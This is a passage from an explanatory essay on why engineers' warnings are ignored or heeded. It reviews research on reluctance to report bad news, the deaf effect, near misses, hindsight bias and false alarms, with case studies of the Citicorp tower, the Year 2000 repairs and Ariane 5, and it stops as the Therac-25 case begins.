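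The two directions affect each other. More contact with users would have improved the engineers' warning before Dhahran. But it would not have helped Hawley much, since he knew the users well and told the developers what worried him. Consulting people earlier does little when those in charge have already heard the warning and disagree.

### What Ding infers for military AI

Ding expects military AI to have these problems too, because the armed forces will buy it as software, however new the technology is. He thinks scholars and officials pay too much attention to novel dangers, such as machines making decisions too fast for people to follow, and too little to the familiar ones. He wants the Pentagon to involve operators while it is still deciding what a system should do, and to let contractors revise the design as they learn. Some of its project managers believe instead that strict requirements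 set from the top make a system safer.

Ding is sceptical that the Pentagon will change. It has praised faster, more flexible development for years, mostly for the sake of efficiency, but an assessment by the Software Engineering Institute found that its practice lagged well behind what it said. Large contractors earn money from projects run in the old way and have little reason to give them up. He also accepts that constant updating without a fixed specification may be unsuitable for systems such as nuclear command and control.

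Ding's proposal is most convincing for AI tools whose operators can recognise a bad result and report it. A planner in the Kabul airlift could see that the schedule wasn't loading. But Hawley thinks the Patriot crew that fired at a false track probably did not know it had hit a friendly plane. Operators of such a system may have nothing to report until somebody has died, so the military would have to rely more on what the system's designers and testers know. Ding's theory also barely addresses suppliers that object to how the military wants to use their product, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

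Air defence systems have operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", but Hawley cautions that nobody has clearly defined the term. In practice, he writes, it has often meant little more than having someone sit at the controls. The Army changed its procedures and training after 2003, but crews still run into the same kinds of incidents when tests of new Patriot software depart from the script.

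## Experiments and surveys on reporting and hearing bad news

In small-scale experiments, psychologists put many people in the same situation, change one detail for a random half of them, and compare what the two halves do. If the halves behave differently, the detail is very probably the cause. The Challenger telephone conference can't be tested this way, because nobody can repeat it with a less impatient customer to see whether Thiokol's managers still change their minds. However, people in a laboratory don't stand to lose a contract or a life, as people in a real deployment might.

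### Passing on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had participants learn of a telephone message for a man called Glen, who had not arrived yet. Glen was to call home for good news in some cases and bad news in others. Participants were more willing to tell him about good news than bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the *MUM effect*, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

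According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the researchers designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for keeping quiet. The messenger had no history with Glen, no part in causing the news, and no obvious reward or punishment to expect for delivering it. An engineer who warns a manager has to consider all of these. Most of them probably make the engineer more reluctant, though a professional duty to report encourages speaking up.

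Although participants were reluctant to deliver bad news, all but one gave Glen the message after he prompted them, according to the student blogger Vaswani (2014). If that is right, a simple question from the recipient gets most bad news delivered. Unfortunately, nobody seems to have asked Huntsville how long a Patriot's computer could stay on.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried either good or bad news for the addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. The people who found the cards did not know they were in a study. They sent on more of the good news than the bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. This gives little reason to expect that people will overcome their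 reluctance when the news matters.

Later experimenters have also found that people are reluctant to give bad news, but the experimenters disagree about why. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), 330 women worked in pairs, and one gave the other good or bad news. The messengers were as reluctant to give bad news to close friends as to strangers, and the results fitted the idea that messengers worry about how they will look. In *It’s More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 people had good or bad news to give face to face, by text message or by email. The channel made no difference, and the results fitted the idea that messengers privately fear upsetting the recipient.

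The right remedy depends on why people withhold bad news. An anonymous reporting line protects the messenger's reputation, so it should help if people are worried about how they look. It would do much less for an engineer who stays quiet to avoid upsetting a colleague. Neither motive explains the cases of Applegate and Dunn, who wrote down their warnings within weeks or months of the incidents that worried them. If the MUM effect affected those cases, it was probably among the managers who would have had to pass the warning on to another company.

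Mark Keil, an information systems researcher, and his colleagues have studied the same reluctance in troubled software projects. In *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (2004), Keil, Smith and colleagues write that senior managers can take weeks, months or even years to become fully aware of problems in a large project. In *Reporting bad news on software projects* (2007), Keil, Im and Mähring add that personal risk makes people more reluctant to report bad news, and that those who do often lose face.

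Keil's experiments vary the circumstances in which someone decides whether to speak up. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage the project's failure would do if the participant said nothing. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* examined whether it matters that the participant can blame somebody else. It distinguished between whether somebody ought to report the state of the project and whether the participant would be willing to do it.

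Those two answers can differ in practice. Robert Ebeling at Thiokol thought the company should stop shipping motors, but told only the other members of the seal team. A manager who wants to hear about such doubts gains little by persuading engineers that safety matters, because they already believe it, and would gain more by making it easier for them to speak up.

The software experiments are closer to engineering than the message for Glen is, but they still differ from a launch decision. The bad news in them is that a project is in trouble, which usually means it is late or over budget. Someone who keeps quiet about a delay might well speak up about a danger to life, though the postcards are a reason not to count on that.

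### Discounting it

A decision-maker can hear that a project is in trouble and carry on regardless. Researchers in Keil's field call this the *deaf effect*. It is the laboratory counterpart of cases in which somebody hears a warning and overrules it.

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, tested how people respond to bad news about a project with a role-playing experiment in which participants acted as the person in charge. Participants who thought the message was relevant were willing to change course. Perceived relevance depended largely on how credible the person reporting the bad news seemed and on whether that person was a man or a woman. A conference paper from the same year, *The Deaf Effect Response to Whistle-Blowing in Information Systems Projects*, also lists credibility as a factor, but its second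 factor is how much the message stood out, not gender, so the gender result needs some caution.

Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, studied how people respond to bad news about a project. Men were more willing than women to take risks and less likely to perceive them, which made them more likely to ignore the report. The person reporting the news affected the decision by changing how relevant the report seemed and how risky the project looked.

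According to Cuellar's *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), decision-makers dismiss a warning most easily when the messenger lacks credibility and they already think failure is unlikely. They are even more likely to dismiss it if they overestimate their own control over events or if they think the organisation is highly political, because the warning can then look like an attempt to gain advantage.

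Horizon fits this description well. The Post Office suspected subpostmasters of carelessness or theft, so their complaints had little credibility, and it maintained that the software was reliable, so the complaints also seemed irrelevant. Challenger fits only half of it. Nobody at Marshall thought Boisjoly was incompetent or had an ulterior motive. But the managers there had seen 24 shuttle flights return, and when failure seems very unlikely, even a respected engineer's doubts may not seem to matter much.

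Real managers don't know which warnings are true, so it is sensible for them to give less weight to people who are often wrong. A participant who ignores an unreliable colleague may likewise be making the best use of poor information, although the term "deaf effect" implies that the participant should have listened. The experiments show that credibility affects the decision, but they can't show that managers give it too much weight, because that depends on how often people with low credibility are right. It is hard, however, to think of a good reason for the reporter's gender to matter.

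### Near misses

A low estimate of the risk may make warnings easy to dismiss. One source of low estimates is the *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, and employees and contractors of NASA, to judge a space project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the manager whose mission failed, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure. An organisation that rates its managers this way will promote people who take risks and happen to succeed.

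Dillon and Tinsley then had people make risky choices themselves. In one task, participants drove a simulated rover and had to consider damage to its wheels. All of them saw the same data on failures, but one group also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

This might simply be good reasoning, because getting through a storm undamaged is evidence about the risk. Suppose a driver thinks that a storm breaks the wheels either 10 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time, and considers these equally likely. The risk in the first storm is then 25 percent. Three storms without damage are much more likely if the true figure is 10 percent (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) than if it is 40 percent (0.6³ ≈ 0.22), so the driver can lower the estimate for the fourth storm to about 17 percent. But a driver who already knows from good data that the risk is 40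 percent learns nothing about it from three storms without damage.

Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not account for their results. People with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so they could be more willing to take a risk even when they agreed that the odds had not changed. This suggests that giving managers better estimates of the odds may not be enough to make them more cautious.

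The shuttle's seals were a more complicated case than the rover because nobody had reliable figures for how often they would fail. Each safe return was some evidence that the joint worked, but each burnt ring was evidence that it did not work as its designers intended. An engineer who inspects the soot sees mostly signs of a problem, while a manager who reviews the flight record sees mostly safe returns, and both can be reasoning sensibly from the evidence they see.

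In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) asked people what they would do about an approaching hurricane. Those who had read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read about no near miss. This effect disappeared when the story included obvious damage. Reading about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but didn't change how much they liked taking risks.

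The same near miss can therefore reassure people or warn them, depending on which part of it they notice. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, calls the two readings "resilient" (good work prevented the accident) and "vulnerable" (luck prevented it). Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a summary of experiments from 2012 in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

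Most of the near misses in the accident histories could be read either as evidence of safety or as warnings. When a shuttle came back with its first O-ring burnt and its second intact, an official could say that the backup had worked. A DC-10 lost its door and part of its floor over Windsor, and McDonnell Douglas still called it an isolated incident. Visible damage was evidently not enough to alarm a company that would have had to pay for the repair. The hurricane experiment did not reproduce this incentive, since its participants had nothing to gain from being reassured.

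AIHA's article says the research is "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming, which is too strong given the hurricane result. It also suggests that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened. Kelly and Dunn saw the one at Davis-Besse that way. But working at a space agency evidently doesn't prevent the mistake of finding near misses reassuring, because the NASA participants made it just as the students did.

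BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on Peter Madsen's research into the agency's uncrewed missions, which drew on NASA's own records. People catalogued near misses better, and used them more to improve operations, when leaders backed up their talk about safety and stressed the importance of the project. Columbia launched in a period when few near misses were reported. The research was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time as the leaders' behaviour, but it covers engineers at work, with careers to consider, rather than participants in a laboratory.

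Together, the experiments suggest how a run of luck could lead people to ignore a warning. A near miss makes the danger feel smaller, and a decision-maker who feels safe finds the next warning irrelevant. These two effects come from separate experiments with different tasks, so combining them is an inference. The combined process is close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance, but it can happen in one person within half an hour, without any organisation involved. It also leaves out the official reviews and signatures that Vaughan thought turned a feeling of safety into NASA's policy.

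### Knowing how it ended

Readers of an accident report already know that the accident happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The British had better resources, while the roughly 12,000 Gurkhas were brave and knew the mountains. Students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some were not told how the war ended. The others, in four groups, read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, and this sentence was false for three of the groups.

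These were the average estimates in a group of 100 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem:

| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who thought an outcome had happened judged it much more likely, even though all the students had read the same passage. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four stories, which allowed 24 comparisons, and the estimate rose in every one. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, so the war story had a larger effect than most of the others.

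Asking people to set aside their knowledge of an outcome made little difference. In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and were then asked to answer as if they did not know it, but their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students guessed what other students who had not heard the outcome would have said. Those who had been given an outcome themselves guessed 8.7 points too high.

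The third experiment most resembles an inquiry. An investigator who asks whether a manager should have seen the danger has to guess what someone who didn't know about the accident would have thought. Fischhoff's students did this badly, even without the pressure from grieving relatives and newspapers that investigators can face.

The bias affects how people judge evidence as well as probabilities. The passage on the war mentioned that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.11 among students who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who weren't told the outcome. Similarly, after a cargo door came off and 346 people died, Applegate's memo about cargo doors seems to be the most important document in Convair's files.

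Hindsight can also distort witnesses' memories of their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a further study in which students estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. An engineer who says "I always knew that would fail" may therefore be sincere but wrong. This is a good reason to trust a dated memo far more than Jaffe's recollection, 35 years after the Vincennes incident, of his worries about the Aegis display.

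People can reasonably revise some of their judgments after an accident. Fischhoff notes that a judge who had seen four similar wars could reasonably learn from a fifth, and a crash teaches people about a door. The mistake is to believe that the lesson was available beforehand. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the original paper, calls this a form of overconfidence because people underestimate how much they still have to learn.

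An increase of 10 points would not make an absurd warning in the case histories look obvious. But Fischhoff found that estimates for less likely outcomes rose proportionally more. The estimate for one outcome of a near-riot in Atlanta rose from 11.2 to 30.6 percent. Disasters are usually much less likely than that in advance, and none of the experiment's outcomes started below about 6 percent, so these figures don't show how much knowing about a crash inflates the estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk.

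Replications have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, puts the effect size at *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in units of the usual spread within a group. At 0.60, an average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73 percent of those who don't.

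Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil after publishing their analysis plan. They found no significant difference in the individual comparisons, but combining them all gave a small effect of *d* = 0.12, which would put the average person who knows the outcome above only about 55 percent of those who don't. FORRT counts Pinto (2024) as a second failed replication, but that work also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may well be the same research.

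Hindsight bias is therefore probably real, and its size seems to vary a lot between groups of people or kinds of material. Readers of the accident histories should discount any claim that a manager "must have known", though they can't say by how much. The bias distorts judgments of how convincing a memo was to somebody who had not yet heard of the accident, but it doesn't affect the memo's wording or date.

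### Asking engineers directly

Surveys can reach people whose warnings were never examined by an inquiry because no accident followed. They record what people say about their own work, and seldom show whether the concerns those people raised were right.

Boeing relies on some of its own employees to check and approve parts of its planes on the FAA's behalf. Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while the 737 MAX was in development. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who led the House investigation of the plane, wrote in a letter to their colleagues that 39 percent of those who answered had perceived undue pressure, and that 29 percent worried about what might happen if they reported it.

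The survey is unusually valuable because Boeing collected the answers almost two years before the first crash, so hindsight can't have affected them. The answers also show that fear of reporting was fairly common among people whose job was to report problems. But both figures are shares of the people who answered, and they could be too high or too low, because employees with a grievance may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire and frightened ones less likely. We would also need answers to the same question from another manufacturer to tell whether 39 percent is high.

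Feeling pressure also doesn't mean that a particular part was unsafe, since an employee might feel pressed to approve a sound part quickly. The survey makes it more believable that Boeing's staff would have kept a worry about MCAS to themselves, but it doesn't show that anybody did.

Some Boeing employees did report problems. DeFazio and Larsen mention a supervisor on the MAX's assembly line who raised safety problems and "schedule pressure" with senior management four months before the Lion Air crash. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes employees at several levels who knew that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX planes. Some of them began the process of telling customers, but the information never left the company. The committee did not think this had directly endangered any aircraft. It could not say why the information was not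 passed on, and a survey about fear of reporting would not have explained this either.

Surveys of software developers mostly cover ethics, which is a wider subject than failure. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 421 developers by the research firm RIWI, more than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Almost three quarters said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security feature for watching citizens.

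IT Brew takes the second figure to mean that most engineers would turn a blind eye, but the answers don't show that. A developer who objected to a feature, lost the argument and then built it, as Jaffe did with the Aegis display, would truthfully answer yes to RIWI's question. Others may think some surveillance is justified. The figure on regret doesn't show how many of these developers foresaw the harm, because people usually feel regret after they have seen what happened.

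*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of what happens to concerns. The researchers asked software engineers whether they had "ever had ethical concerns with a software system they were asked to contribute to", and what they did about it. The survey was open for 87 days in 2022 and was advertised on Twitter, on programming forums and at a developer meetup. The researchers received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the people who responded. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Widder and colleagues warn that, because participants chose to take part, the results can't show how common any concern is.

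The most frequent concerns were military uses of the software (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Few were predictions that a system would break, as Boisjoly's was. Someone who objects to working on drones, for example, usually expects the drone to work. The comparison between small and large concerns is the most useful part of the research for understanding why warnings are ignored.

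One interviewee noticed an error affecting the safety of construction cranes. Everybody was on edge after several highly publicised crane accidents, and the company investigated at once and traced the error to data entry. Another engineer suggested that a virtual-reality product should work for people with one hand. The company did nothing, and she heard that "nobody asked for it", which is almost exactly what RCA's managers had told Jaffe about the altitude indicator. A third, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the whole business but saw no point in telling the founders, because he thought they would simply let him leave.

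Widder and colleagues conclude that concerns are harder to resolve the more they challenge the organisation's purpose. Engineers also held back because they needed the money or because their right to stay in the country depended on the job. The crane case suggests that recent accidents elsewhere can make a company listen, much as visible damage did in the hurricane experiment. The crane concern was also cheap to act on, whereas Applegate wanted McDonnell Douglas to rework a plane that was already on sale. His situation was probably closer to that of the payday lender's engineer.

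In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers' own preferences are often the problem, whereas all the research described so far treats the engineer as the person who sees the problem. They used an AI model to pick out the 286 incidents that had happened at work from 1,256 in a public database of harm from AI. They also asked 202 workers and 197 AI developers how an AI system should behave in particular tasks, for example whether it should be imaginative or practical when drafting a legal case.

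In about 83 percent of the incidents matched to a task, the system had a trait that workers did not want and that apparently led to the harm. For 74 percent of the mismatched tasks, the developers surveyed preferred the trait that the workers disliked. Developers tended to favour speed where workers wanted explanations, and basic systems where workers wanted precise ones.

The 74 percent figure is a weak basis for blaming anyone. The researchers recruited the developers separately from the incidents, so the figure compares the preferences of developers in general with systems that other people built. An AI model also judged whether each incident would have happened without the unwanted trait. The researchers did not ask whether any developer had warned of the harm or whether a manager had insisted on the faster system, so the people who built these systems may have argued for precision and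 been overruled.

The result bears on the assumption that designers whose warnings are ignored understand the danger better than users do. A developer who thinks speed matters most will not warn anybody that a system is too fast. Similarly, the Patriot's technicians did not push a warning that they thought few crews needed.

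## False alarms, heeded warnings and failures nobody foresaw

Nearly all the warnings described so far became known because investigators looked for them after a disaster. Warnings that were mistaken, or that somebody acted on in time, mostly stay in the files, so these cases can't show how often warnings fail.

### What a collection of disasters leaves out

Suppose organisations deploy 1,000 systems, 20 of which will fail disastrously if nobody steps in. Suppose also that engineers warn about 80 percent of the systems that will fail and 10 percent of those that won't.

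| Invented example | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers warn | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Engineers do not warn | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An investigator who studies the 20 disasters will find that engineers warned about 16 of them, or 80 percent. Managers who receive all 114 warnings will see only 16 come true, or 14 percent, so they are right to say that most warnings come to nothing. The engineers are still good at their jobs. A system they warn about is seven times as likely to fail as the average one, and a system they don't warn about has less than a 0.5 percent chance of failing.

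Now suppose managers act on three quarters of the warnings, and that acting always prevents the failure. Twelve of the 16 foreseen disasters never happen. That leaves the investigator with eight disasters, four of which have a warning on file, and all four warnings were ignored. An investigator who looks only at disasters would therefore underestimate how often managers heed warnings, even without hindsight bias.

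A warning with a 14 percent chance of being right may still deserve action. If acting on it would prevent the loss, doing so is worthwhile on average when it costs less than 14 percent of that loss. Suppose each failure would cost $100 million and each delay $5 million. Heeding all 114 warnings would then cost $570 million and prevent $1.6 billion in losses. If each delay cost $20 million, heeding them all would cost $2.28 billion, more than the losses prevented. Restarting a Patriot's computer took a minute and a half, so even a very doubtful warning would have justified it. Statisticians later estimated a 13 percent chance that Challenger's joints would fail, which clearly justified waiting for warmer weather too.

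Studying more failures doesn't show which causes make failure more likely unless successes are studied too. Aloisio and Marais (2020), in *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, compared 30 accidents with 33 failed projects and sorted 966 findings from the reports into 23 causes. Poor supervision appeared in 77 percent of the accidents and 76 percent of the project failures. They advise organisations to look first for the causes that appear most often. But they included no successful projects, so they can't tell whether poor supervision is less common when projects succeed.

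Aloisio and Marais also found that people had failed to learn from earlier failures in half of the accidents but only 9 percent of the failed projects. They think some differences of this kind arise because accident investigators search more thoroughly. If so, the number of missed warnings in a report depends partly on how hard somebody looked for them.

### Counting false alarms

The most thorough attempt to count false alarms concerns health and the environment. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which authorities had received early warnings and done nothing. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but got no suitable ones. For a second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find such examples themselves. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*,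 collects 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from four works.

They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Authorities had to have acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on journal articles where there were no reviews. Their list of cases gives these totals:

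| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm, but authorities took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

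The other three false alarms were American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the US government's reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers, and that fear of them is misplaced.

Their figures don't support such a broad conclusion. The warning that the MMR vaccine was linked to autism was wrong, and it led British parents to have fewer children vaccinated, but it isn't among the four false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms that led to no official action were also mistaken, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so about one in three of the decided cases would be a false alarm. Another 32 cases are undecided, and many may stay that way because it is very hard to prove that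 something is harmless. At the time, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

Hansen and Tickner began with alleged false alarms, not a sample of all warnings. Their work shows that critics' lists of unfounded scares are unreliable, but it can't show what share of all warnings are wrong. They also accept that other researchers might classify some of the cases differently. The European Environment Agency's collection of ignored dangers isn't a sample of all warnings either. By the agency's own count, only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

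The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976, a new flu virus killed one soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey and made 11 others ill. It resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease.

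Including lawsuits, the programme cost roughly $225 million. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented losses on that scale, a 3 to 6 percent chance of a pandemic was enough to justify the expense, though this calculation leaves out the people the vaccine harmed. One member of the vaccine committee suggested a middle course, making the vaccine but storing it until the disease reappeared. The minutes record no real discussion of this, though some members reportedly rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long.

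False alarms could be either more or less common in engineering projects than in public health. An engineer can send a memo the same afternoon a problem appears, while a health scare usually has to survive years of argument before a government acts, so many weak ones drop out. But engineers can often test a part within weeks and withdraw the warning if it holds, whereas doctors may need decades to learn whether a chemical causes cancer. Critics of regulation also have a reason to collect examples of mistaken bans, but nobody collects mistaken engineering warnings.

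### The Citicorp tower and the Year 2000 repairs

Engineers act on each other's warnings all the time, usually without anyone outside the project hearing about it. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the official report on the loss of a European rocket, Lions (1996) writes that reviewers in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". Even the strengthening of the Citicorp tower in Manhattan, which is now famous, took 17 years to become public.

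The 59-storey tower stands on four columns at the middle of its sides, because a church occupied one corner of the site. Steel braces inside the walls carry the force of the wind. In *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, Morgenstern (1995) tells how a student telephoned William LeMessurier, the tower's structural engineer, in June 1978 to ask about the columns. LeMessurier defended them. Then, while preparing a class, he calculated the effect of wind striking the tower at a corner. The city's building code required calculations only for wind hitting a face.

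LeMessurier found that a corner wind increased the strain in half of the braces by 40 percent. He had just learned that the builders had bolted the braces' joints instead of welding them. The bolts have to resist the pull of the wind minus the weight of the building pressing the joint together. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. If the pull rises by 40 percent to 140, the bolts carry 65, which is 160 percent more. LeMessurier's staff had also treated the braces as a type of part exempt from the usual safety margin.

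He used wind tunnel data from the Canadian laboratory that had tested the design to calculate that a storm strong enough to bring the building down would occur about once every 16 years. A 400-ton concrete block near the top reduced swaying and lengthened that interval to 55 years, but it needed electricity, and a storm could cut the power.

LeMessurier expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace, and he considered saying nothing, but he told Citicorp on 2 August. The executive he met, John Reed, had an engineering background, and the bank's chairman offered his support the same day. Welders worked at night until October, covering more than 200 joints with steel plates. On 1 September, while the work was still unfinished, a hurricane headed for New York but then turned out to sea.

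LeMessurier's warning had what the warnings about the Patriot and the DC-10 lacked. He could name the weakest joint, give the odds of failure and propose a repair, and he went directly to people who could pay for it. Estimates of the repair cost range from $4.3 million to $8 million, for a building worth $175 million. With a one-in-16 chance of collapse each year, the bank faced an average loss of about $11 million a year on the building alone, so its decision was easier than that of McDonnell Douglas, which would have had to rework a whole fleet. The people who worked in the tower were told less. Citicorp said in a press release that its engineers "have assured us that there is no danger".

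The danger may have been much smaller than LeMessurier thought. *Blown Away*, a post by Dat Duthinh, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a new calculation based on wind-tunnel tests of a building with similar proportions. Duthinh and his colleagues found that wind hitting a face of the tower put more strain on it than wind hitting a corner. They concluded that if the tower was safe in face winds, it was also safe in corner winds, and the repairs were unnecessary.

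Duthinh then obtained results from the original wind-tunnel tests. *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* (Duthinh, 2020) suggests how the mistake arose. A corner wind pushes on two faces at once, and LeMessurier appears to have added the full force on one face to the full force on the other, as if both peaked at the same instant, which they don't. But computers in the 1970s could not follow the strain in each brace from moment to moment, so engineers had to simplify.

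This doesn't prove that the alarm was false. The tower was safe in corner winds only if it was safe in face winds, and the missing safety margin would have weakened the bolted joints in any wind. Duthinh calls corner winds the major but not the only reason for the repairs. The tower's survival doesn't settle the question either, because the tower was strengthened. LeMessurier's decision looks sensible either way. Even if the true risk was a tenth of his estimate, the average loss avoided would have covered the cost of the repairs in about four to seven years.

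The student's identity is also in dispute. NIST names Diane Hartley, who wrote her Princeton thesis on the tower. But the architect Lee DeCarolis says he made the call. In *Citicorp Building*, he recalls knowing nothing about corner winds and never telling LeMessurier that anything was wrong. If he is right, the warning came entirely from the designer, after an outsider asked a naive question.

After the year 2000 repairs, engineers again struggled to prove what they had prevented, this time on a far larger scale. Programmers had warned that the many programs storing only the last two digits of the year would treat 2000 as 1900 and get ages, interest payments and expiry dates wrong. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting the code. When the date arrived, some systems failed, but there was no catastrophe. Some people concluded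 that the repairs had worked, and others that the programmers had exaggerated.

Sceptics argue that countries and small firms that had prepared much less had only slightly more trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries and firms depended less on old, custom-built software and benefited from corrections suppliers had already made to products sold everywhere. A fair test would have compared similar systems with and without repairs, but few owners of an important system would have agreed to leave it unrepaired.

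A programmer could confirm that the fault was real by setting the clock forward on a copy of a program and watching it go wrong. It remains unclear how much harm the failures would have done. Checking in advance was probably worth the money for a payroll system or a power station, but for a minor system it might well have been cheaper to wait and see what broke.

### Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

Engineers gave no warning of four of the 20 failures in the invented example. The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5, which Lions investigated, seems to be a real case of this kind. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course after about 37 seconds, broke up and exploded.

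Ariane 5's guidance relied on a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement, using software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this function, but its developers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

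The program converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times as fast, and the number became too large. The unit running the program was designed to shut itself down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

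Engineers had looked for this type of error. They identified seven numbers that might not fit and protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that the other three, including the one that failed, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's flight path. The companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification, so its supplier didn't test for it. In 1992 the project also decided to simulate the unit in tests of the whole system. Lions considered the reasons for this technically valid, but thought that testing the real unit could have revealed the fault.

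The Lions report mentions nobody who predicted the failure. The board was looking for technical causes, not dissenters, so somebody may have objected without the report recording it. But none of the four ways for a warning to fail seems to apply, because the designers apparently had no warning to give. They had helped to make the decision, and a right to stop the launch would have been no use to them. A written statement of the software's tested limits might have helped. The report recommended that the makers of every critical device declare such limits. An engineer who read that the unit was valid only for Ariane 4's flight path could have asked for a test without suspecting that any particular value would cause a failure.

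With the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, the maker had too much confidence in its own product. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. (This is Clark Turner, a computer scientist, and not Barry Turner, who studied disasters.)

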